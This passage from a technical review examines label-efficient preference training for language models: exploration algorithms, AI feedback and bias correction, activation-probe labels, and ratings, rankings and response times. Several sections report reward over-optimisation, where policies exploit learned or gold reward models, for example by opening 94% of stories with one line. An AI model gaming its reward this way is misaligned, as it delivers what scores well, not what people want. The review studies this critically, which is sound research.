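But training on-policy doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories with on-policy DPO. Smaller Qwen3 models judged the stories, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes provided the gold-standard ratings. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501 by step 460.

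That judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on a fixed set of stories more often than direct judges, which gave only a verdict, did. Yet policies trained with the direct judges reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Like the work on reward variance, these results show that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy.

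Gao and colleagues' 6-billion and 1.2-billion-parameter policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, but Raychev and colleagues, using a reasoning judge, found that larger policies peaked earlier in training. Their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run. Steps and KL divergence are different measures, so the larger policy's KL divergence may just have grown faster per step.

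The gold ratings may also be misleading. In one of the best direct-judge runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line, which suggests that the policy had learned to exploit a weakness in the gold model too. A different judge preferred the stories from direct-judge training in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show whether they were better.

### Updating after every 64 labels

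If more labels of the same kind add so little, developers may gain more by collecting labels differently. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the labelers. It scored both responses to a prompt, then picked the winner at random, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for those scores.

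They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Who writes the labeled responses | When the models update | Which pair gets a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all the labels are in | Two random responses |
| Periodic | Latest policy | Retrained from scratch every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Two random responses out of 16 |
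| Information-directed | Current policy | After every 64 labels | The most disputed pair out of 16 |

All four first train a reward model, then use it to train the policy. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, but couldn't make this competitive.

The information-directed version uses an ensemble to estimate how uncertain its reward model is. Training 100 separate models would take far too much compute, so the members share one large network and differ only in small networks attached to the end. Each member has a part with fixed random weights and a part that learns from the labels. The random parts make the members' predictions differ on unfamiliar responses, and training brings the predictions closer together where there is enough data. The whole ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

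One batch works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, choosing every token from its five most likely options.
2. Each prompt has 120 possible pairs of responses. For every pair, the 100 ensemble members each predict the probability that one response beats the other.
3. The pair whose predictions vary most goes to the simulated labeler, so the batch yields 64 labels.
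4. The main reward model updates on these labels. Each ensemble member then updates its own small network, while the shared one stays frozen.
5. The updated main reward model scores all 16 responses to each prompt. The policy trains on the labeled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
6. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts and trains on pairs that the reward model picks, without any new labels.

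Step 3 avoids some weaknesses of the selection rules in the previous section. If every member gives a pair a 50% chance, the variance is zero, so the algorithm doesn't use labels on pairs that all members rate as close. Very large reward differences also count for less, because the sigmoid flattens them. With the four reward models in the earlier example, the rule would pick B and C, even though the members' estimates of the reward difference vary more for A and C.

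For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the least disputed pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most disputed pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

### The nudge that prevents collapse

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate limits the damage, but Asghari and colleagues found that both cost performance. They instead add a small constant to the number that multiplies each response's gradient:

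multiplier = predicted chance of beating the other response − 1/2 + nudge

Suppose the reward model gives one response an 80% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the multipliers for the two responses are 0.3 and −0.3. A nudge of, say, 0.05 changes them to 0.35 and −0.25, so training raises the probability of the better response a little more than it lowers that of the worse one.

This benefit is surprising, because a constant baseline doesn't change the average gradient when responses are sampled from the policy itself. Asghari and colleagues don't explain it, but the reason may be their sampling method, in which the policy picks only from its five most likely tokens. The gradient of log pi, averaged over those picks, equals the gradient of the logarithm of the five tokens' total probability. The nudge therefore moves probability towards these five tokens and away from the rest of the vocabulary.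 Without it, lowering the probability of worse responses could gradually push probability onto tokens that the policy never samples and so never learns to avoid, much like the displacement in DPO.

The update also penalizes drift from a moving average of the policy's recent parameters. Because this average moves with the policy, the penalty slows the policy down without limiting how far it can eventually move from the starting model.

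### Separating online updates from exploration

Asghari and colleagues measured quality as the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulator would prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed algorithm matched the quality that offline training reached with 200,000. Periodic and plain online training did better than offline training but worse than the information-directed algorithm. The paper plots all four curves but does not report how many labels each change saved.

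Comparing the online and information-directed algorithms isolates the effect of exploration fairly well. The two differ in the ensemble, the choice of pairs and the size of the output network, but a larger network didn't improve the other algorithms in tests.

The benefit of online updating is harder to isolate. The online algorithm labels fresh responses, but it also uses the nudge and trains on the best and worst of 16 responses, whereas the offline policy trains on two random ones. Some of its advantage could come from these stronger contrasts. Periodic training can't separate the effects at 20,000 labels, because it is identical to offline training until its first update, after 25,600 labels.

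Using fewer labels doesn't seem to require generating more text. The information-directed algorithm generates at least 32 responses per label, or about 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Offline training generates 400,000 responses to get 200,000 labels. If it also uses batches of 64 prompts, it generates about 400,000 more while training the policy.

A later experiment gives a rough idea of what exploration can add to a method that is already online. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) trains an ensemble of reward models, and each member votes for the best of 20 responses to a prompt. If the votes are split, a labeler compares two of the responses. If the members mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the labeler's, so that it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes.

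The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of labels in brackets.

| Policy | Online DPO, end of training | AERO, first checkpoint | AERO, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 13.6% (6,800) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 40.6% (6,600) | 44.4% (18,300) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 10.0% (5,700) | 11.7% (27,300) |

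AERO matched the final result of online DPO with about a ninth of the labels on Qwen and a sixth on the larger Llama. On the smaller Llama, online DPO reached 10.2% before declining, and AERO needed somewhere between 5,700 and 16,900 labels to beat that. The first checkpoints come from single runs, so these ratios are rough.

Part of the saving came from choosing which prompts to label. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the labeler at random, the policy did worse at every label count. Active selection worked better here than it did for Oh and colleagues, and may have done so because Singhal and colleagues measured uncertainty with an ensemble instead of the entropy of the policy's text.

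*AERO* isn't a replication of the Google DeepMind result, because it uses smaller models, DPO and a different labeler, a reward model that never makes a random error. A faithful replication would be difficult, since Asghari and colleagues say they didn't intend to give enough detail to reproduce their results.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would match a billion offline labels with a million of its own. They fit each win-rate curve with

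win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels. The constant a is the number of labels at which the formula gives an even match with the starting model. The exponent b determines how fast the remaining losses shrink, since ten times as many labels multiply the loss rate by 10^(−b). The paper doesn't state the fitted values, but the two reported gains are enough to work out the ratio of the exponents:

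1. Offline training with N labels matches online training with n labels when (N / a_offline)^b_offline = (n / a_online)^b_online.
2. Solving for N gives a constant × n^(b_online / b_offline).
3. The gain is N / n, so it grows like n^(b_online / b_offline − 1).
4. Between 20,000 and a million labels, n grows 50-fold and the gain grows 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000. The exponent in step 3 is therefore log 100 / log 50 = 1.18.
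5. The online exponent must be about 2.2 times the offline one.

Everything depends on that ratio staying the same far beyond the data:

| Online exponent / offline exponent | Gain at 20,000 labels | Gain at a million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 71 |
| 2 | 10 | 500 |
| 2.18 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 3,500 |

If the online and offline curves had the same exponent, the online algorithm's gain would stay at tenfold. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, each with one label, so the projection extends the online curve at least fivefold and the offline curve 5,000-fold. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also accepts the tenfold gain within the simulation but is more cautious about the thousandfold figure.

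The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. The work on over-optimisation suggests that the offline win rate could instead level off or decline. If it levelled off below the online win rate, no number of offline labels would be enough to match online training, and the gain would be infinite. The online win rate could also level off first, which would make the gain smaller than projected.

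A large ratio of labels can also correspond to a moderate difference in quality, because the flatter the offline curve, the more labels it takes to match a given improvement. If the offline exponent were 0.1, a thousand times as many labels would halve the loss rate, for example by raising the win rate from 80% to 90%. That improvement would be valuable, but much smaller than "1,000 times more efficient" suggests.

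### What simulated labelers can't test

The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment can detect a policy that exploits the learned reward model, but not one that exploits the simulator. If the simulator overrates a certain style, an algorithm that learns the simulator's preferences faster will also adopt that style faster and get a higher win rate for it.

The simulated choices are also easier to learn from than people's. Their random errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, as the reward model assumes. Every choice reflects the same set of preferences, and none of the errors come from tiredness or from missing a mistake in a fluent answer. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results should carry over to people because a simulator much larger than the policy behaves in complex enough ways. A larger simulator does make the task harder, but it doesn't reproduce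 disagreement between people. That disagreement may affect this algorithm more than random selection, because the algorithm looks for disputed pairs.

Waiting for people to label each batch would also take time. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, so if each round took an hour, labeling alone would take 13 days of continuous work.

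## Cheaper labels and richer feedback

People need time to produce labels, even for an algorithm that needs only 20,000. Developers can have a model do most of the labeling, which costs little but adds the model's biases and mistakes to the labels. They can also ask people for more than a choice between two responses, such as a rating or a written explanation, but this takes longer.

### AI feedback

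In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human labelers. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. It starts from a list of written principles and has two stages:

1. A model answers prompts, criticises its answers in light of a principle, and rewrites them. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
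2. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the one that fits a principle better. These labels train a reward model, and reinforcement learning continues as in RLHF.

People write the principles, but the labeling model interprets them in each case. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the model draws on its pretraining data to judge whether a principle applies. The policy therefore learns a mixture of the written principles and the labeling model's interpretation of them.

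AI labels match human ones better on some pairs than on others. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people judged 100 pairs of corrections to ungrammatical text, each of which already had three AI verdicts. When the AI verdicts were unanimous, they matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other. When the verdicts were split, the majority matched the consensus 57.9% of the time. Each group had only 50 pairs, and the percentages exclude pairs on which people reached no consensus.

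In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), AI labels agreed with human labels more often when the model scored two responses separately than when it compared them directly.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites 2024 results in which training on AI labels (RLAIF) matched RLHF on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. But if a language model also judges the trained policies, such a comparison can miss errors that the judge and the labeler share.

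### Errors that don't average out

Suppose an AI judge adds 1 unit of reward to the longer of two responses. If the shorter response's true reward is 0.5 higher, the judge will still pick the longer one 62% of the time, and collecting more labels will only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Random label flips weaken the measured preference but don't reverse it, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels.

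Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, list three known biases of AI judges: they favour longer answers, answers in the first position, and answers from models similar to themselves. Developers can cancel the second by swapping the order, but the others affect every label. Xia and colleagues correct for them with a small set of pairs that have both a human and an AI label:

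corrected loss = loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss on the small set with AI labels − loss on the small set with human labels)

For example, suppose the AI judge prefers the longer response in 65% of a large dataset. On the small set, the judge prefers it 66% of the time and people 55%. The judge's bias is about 11 points, so people would probably prefer the longer response in about 54% of the large dataset. If different models wrote the two sets of responses, the method also reweights the small set to resemble the large one.

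The correction works best when the judge is fairly good. In the example, the variance of the estimated bias is roughly the rate at which the judge and people disagree, divided by the number of human labels. An estimate from the human labels alone has a variance of about 0.25 divided by the same number. The AI labels therefore help only if the judge disagrees with people on less than about a quarter of the pairs.

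Xia and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries, using an AI judge they had deliberately biased towards long summaries. The judge's labels matched the clean labels 63% of the time. The table shows how often the trained policies' summaries beat those in the dataset.

| Share of clean labels | Ordinary DPO on the mixture | Corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
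| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| 100% | 81.6% | – |

With 10% clean labels, the corrected version did about as well as ordinary DPO with 30%, using roughly 3,000 fewer clean labels out of 14,764. However, the "clean" labels came from another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which also judged the results. Under a second judge, the same two policies scored 72.5% and 72.9%. The main comparisons also omit a policy trained only on the small clean set, which would be a useful baseline because the second judge disagreed with the clean labels on more than a quarter of pairs.

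### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

AI judges are least suitable when developers want the preferences of a group that the judge doesn't represent. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, start from a few labels by members of the group and extend them to a large dataset:

1. People label about 500 pairs.
2. The language model reads each response, and the developers record its activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the last token, in three layers just past the middle of the network.
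3. They train a linear probe, a weighted sum of these activations, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones.
4. The probe scores both responses in up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and the response with the higher score counts as the winner.
5. The model trains on these pairs with DPO or a similar method.

The probe can find information that is missing from the model's answers. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters labelled pairs no better than chance when prompted to judge them, while probes matched the dataset's labels 58% to 62% of the time. People agreed with each other on only about 63% of these pairs.

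Training the probe takes less than a minute on one GPU, and labeling the large dataset adds about 70% to the training time. Galatolo and Beloucif say they could avoid nearly all of this extra time by combining the labeling with training.

The benefit began to appear when the probe was trained on about 100 labels. With 250 labels, the model trained on the probe's output won or tied about 77% of comparisons with the model before preference training. With 500, it won or tied about 81%, and labels beyond that added little. Galatolo and Beloucif then compared DPO on 50,000 labels from the probe with DPO on different numbers of true labels. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the model trained on the probe's labels won and lost. The rest were ties.

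| Model | Against 500 true labels | Against 1,000 | Against 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47–29 | 47–41 | 35–56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38–38 | 33–39 | 30–56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41–30 | 40–34 | 33–51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34–30 | 36–30 | 30–43 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 28–30 | 29–27 | 15–47 |

With Gemma, direct training already outperformed the probe at 1,000 true labels. With the other models, it overtook the probe somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500, so the probe with 500 labels performed as well as direct training on two to five times as many. A developer who can afford 2,500 labels will get better results by training on them directly.

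The formula for random label flips predicts a similar crossover. If the probe is right 58% to 62% of the time and its errors are random, each of its labels is worth between 1/39 and 1/17 of a true label, so 50,000 of them are worth 1,300 to 2,900 true labels. The match may be partly luck, because the probe's errors aren't random. The probe applies the same rule to every pair, so it repeats a mistake wherever the same pattern appears. Its errors were concentrated on pairs of similar length in the dialogue data, and on pairs of different lengths in another dataset, Nectar.

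Galatolo and Beloucif also report that 500 labels can compete with 50,000, mainly in runs that used IPO instead of DPO. In a small test with human judges, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with IPO on the probe's labels beat one trained on 50,000 true labels 76% of the time. With DPO, the model trained on the probe's labels won only 21% of the time. The IPO results are hard to trust as a measure of label quality, because on the other two datasets, IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels at every model size.

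The resulting model learns the preferences of whoever labelled the first 500 pairs. If those people were the most accessible or outspoken members of a community, the probe copies their bias into all 50,000 labels. Galatolo and Beloucif also found that ordinary preference training can weaken the patterns the probe relies on. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from many countries, the activations of pretrained models differed clearly between preferred and rejected responses, but those of their aligned versions differed much less. A developer who wants to adapt a model to a particular community may therefore get better results by training the probe on a version of the model from before preference training.

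### Rewards from another model's probabilities

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, train a policy with no new labels at all. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a second model, the verifier, reads them. Each token's reward is

log verifier(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

Tokens to which the verifier assigns high probability get a high reward, and unlikely ones get a low reward. The method compares these rewards across the group of responses and updates the policy with GRPO.

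This resembles on-policy distillation, but leaves the policy's own probability out of the reward. In distillation, that term stops the policy from concentrating on a few responses. Without it, only the KL penalty does so. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole response, the formula for the optimal policy becomes

optimal(y | x) = ref(y | x) × verifier(y | x)^(1 / beta) / Z(x)

At beta = 0.1, a response that is twice as likely under the verifier gets a multiplier 1,024 times as large. The actual method normalises rewards token by token, so the formula is only a guide, but it shows why the policy could drift towards the verifier's most predictable answers. If the verifier rarely writes C, the excellent response in the earlier example, C gets a low reward however good it is. Gorbett and Shirazi mention that the policy could drift towards the verifier's style, though they didn't see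 this happen in their short runs.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on chat prompts, with a Gemma model as the verifier. The trained models beat their starting versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. One of them, OLMo-1B, won 44% of comparisons against a version trained with DPO on preference labels. The DPO version was therefore somewhat better, though Gorbett and Shirazi call the result a match. The two were closer when each was compared with a third model, with win rates of 36.2% and 37.6%.

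Some of the improvement did not come from the verifier's knowledge. After training with a verifier whose weights were random, Qwen2.5-0.5B still beat its starting version 55.8% of the time, compared with 70% after training with the best real verifiers. "Label-free" applies only to the new training run. The policy learns preferences that the verifier acquired from its pretraining data and any labels its developers used.

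### Ranking several responses

Instead of generating labels without people, developers can get more information from each human judgment. A richer format saves money only if it reduces the total time people spend labeling. For example, if ratings make 30% of labels unnecessary, they save money only if each judgment takes less than 43% longer.

Rankings are the most common of these formats. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1) / 2 pairs, but it can contain at most log2(K!) bits, because there are K! possible orders. For example, a ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs but at most log2(4!) = log2(24) ≈ 4.6 bits. Some of the pairs are redundant, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C.

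| Responses ranked | Pairs | Maximum bits | Bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

Ranking saves labelers time mostly by reducing how much they read. Judging six separate pairs means reading 12 responses, while ranking four responses means reading only those four. The labeler still needs up to five comparisons to sort them, so ranking saves little time if comparing takes longer than reading. As with a single comparison, a ranking also provides less than the maximum possible information when the responses are close in quality.

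Scoring responses numerically would remove the need to sort them. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, claim that scoring K responses reduces the number of samples by a factor that grows like K × log K, or about 24 for eight responses. The reduction can't be that large in the setting they describe, where comparisons contain no errors, because eight responses form only 28 pairs, and comparing every pair takes only 3.5 times as many judgments as scoring each response once. Their scores also came from a language model, so it is unclear how consistently people would score responses.

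### Ratings added to comparisons

Ratings help most when one response is much better than the other, because a comparison then gives little information about the size of the gap. Suppose people rate both responses, and the difference between the ratings equals the true difference plus random noise with standard deviation s. The Fisher information about the true difference is then 1 / s², however large that difference is.

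| Noise in the rating difference | Comparisons it replaces at a true difference of 0 | At 3 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 88 | 600 |
| 1 | 4 | 22 | 150 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 17 |

These figures apply to measuring how much better one response is than another, not to deciding which is better. They also rest on the assumption that everyone uses the rating scale the same way, but two people who agree on the better response may give it quite different scores.

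Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, build ratings into DPO in two ways. In the first, RDPO, the loss for a pair with margin m is

−log sigmoid(beta × m − (beta / beta1) × rating difference)

A large rating difference forces the policy to separate the two responses further before the loss gets small. The constant beta1 is low when developers trust the ratings and high when they don't. The second method, ML-RDPO, adds a separate term to the DPO loss:

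(rating difference − beta × m)² / (2 × variance of the rating noise)

This term pulls the policy's implied reward difference towards the rated one, and developers can leave it out for pairs without ratings.

Viano and colleagues prove that ratings can remove the exponential dependence on the reward range R. Leaving out shared factors, the number of labels in their bound for ML-RDPO grows with the smaller of R² × exp(R) and R² + V, where V is the variance of the rating noise. At R = 5 and V = 1, these are about 3,700 and 26. The ratio of about 140 is between two upper limits and isn't a measured saving.

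Training can still work when some ratings are wrong. The bound for RDPO is never worse than DPO's, apart from constants, if developers set beta1 according to how accurate the ratings are, though in practice they have to guess the right value. When Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs, a Llama model's performance fell quickly with beta1 at 1/40 but hardly changed with beta1 at 1/10. Adding random noise to the ratings had a similar effect. When only half of the pairs had ratings, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO.

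With full ratings, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six tests on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Part of its lead over DPO may come from a weaker KL penalty. If the ratings are accurate, RDPO with beta and beta1 both set to 0.1 has the same optimum as DPO with beta set to 0.05, but the DPO baseline used 0.1. The ratings came from a language model, so the experiments don't measure how much longer people would take to provide them.

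### Which preference is stronger

People may find it easier to compare two preferences than to put a number on either. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, show a labeler two pairs whose winners are already known and ask which winner is better by more. The loss is

−log sigmoid(implied reward difference in the stronger pair − implied reward difference in the weaker pair)

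with the second difference kept within fixed limits. Training changes only the stronger pair's difference. Otherwise the policy could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

One experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B on 5,000 preferences and used GPT-4.1 to judge preference strength in about 10,000 random combinations of two pairs. According to a reward model, the resulting model beat ordinary DPO 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for a version of DPO that used numerical scores. The length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 7.7% for ordinary DPO, 10.4% with scores and 11.1% with strength judgments, so the last two were about equal. Training with strength judgments took 24% longer than ordinary DPO for the same number of steps.

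The extra work would be much greater for human labelers. Labeling 5,000 pairs means reading 10,000 responses. Each strength judgment involves four responses, so 10,000 judgments would add 40,000 responses to read, unless the labelers remembered some. If reading takes most of the time, strength judgments would have to replace more than four fifths of the ordinary labels to save time. Chittepu and colleagues didn't measure the extra work for humans, because GPT-4.1 did the judging.

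Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, looked for signs of strength in labels that people had already given. Their method ranks comparisons by apparent strength and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking. They tried three signals on the MultiPref dataset:

- Agreement between the four annotators of each pair raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test by 3 percentage points. With this signal, the reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training.
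- Annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which could be chance.
- Response time didn't help.

The 30% saving is in the number of pairs, and each pair needs four labels. A developer who would otherwise have bought one label per pair would need 2.8 times as many labels in total (0.7 × 4). The agreement signal is therefore useful mainly for datasets that already have several labels per pair.

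### Response times

The time a person takes to choose costs nothing to record, and in theory it is very informative. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up at random until it reaches a threshold for A or B. It drifts towards the better response at a speed equal to the reward difference D. With thresholds at +1/2 and −1/2, as in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the model gives

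chance of choosing A = sigmoid(D)

average time = tanh(D / 2) / (2 × D)

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing A over B depends on D, the difference between their rewards. When D is large, this chance barely changes with D, but response times still carry information. When D rises from 5 to 6, the chance of choosing A only rises from 99.3% to 99.8%, but the average response time falls by 16%. Distinguishing the two values by two standard errors takes about 1,500 choices without times, or about 60 response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves a general version of this result for linear reward functions, in which the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but polynomially when response times are added.

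Response times can also reveal disagreement that choices alone don't show. In the earlier example, 60% of people preferred A by 3 units and 40% preferred B by 3, which looked like a near-tie. People with strong preferences decide quickly, so the model predicts an average time of 0.15 for this group, compared with 0.25 for people who are almost indifferent. If each choice of A counts as +1/2 and each choice of B as −1/2, the average choice divided by the average time is 0.6, the group's true average preference, whereas the Bradley-Terry estimate was 0.37. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) develops this idea for populations in which strength of preference varies from person to person.

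These results depend on response times that measure only how long the labeler takes to decide. A labeler comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading, and may also take breaks. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on images, which people can take in much faster. In MultiPref, annotators also had to state how strong their preference was and justify it, which Kaufmann and colleagues suggest may have obscured the link between response time and preference strength.

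### Written critiques

In a written critique, an annotator can point out which part of a response is wrong, which a comparison doesn't show. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses critiques to train AI agents to handle private information. Annotators choose the better of two responses, mark whether each one leaks sensitive details or omits necessary ones, describe what it leaked or omitted, and explain their choice.

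Developers can turn these annotations into a reward by giving a language model the annotations for a prompt when it judges new responses to that prompt. Alternatively, they can train a reward model on all the annotations, so that it can judge responses without being given any annotations. In both cases, the model compares every pair in a group of new responses on a scale from −2 to +2, and each response's reward is its average score against the others.

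A judging model can use a single annotated prompt to help score many new responses. The policy learns the annotators' preferences through that model's interpretation of them, so if the model misinterprets a kind of complaint, every score that depends on that interpretation contains the same error. Writing critiques also takes time. If choosing a response takes one minute and explaining the choice takes four more, each critique has to replace more than five comparisons to save labor.
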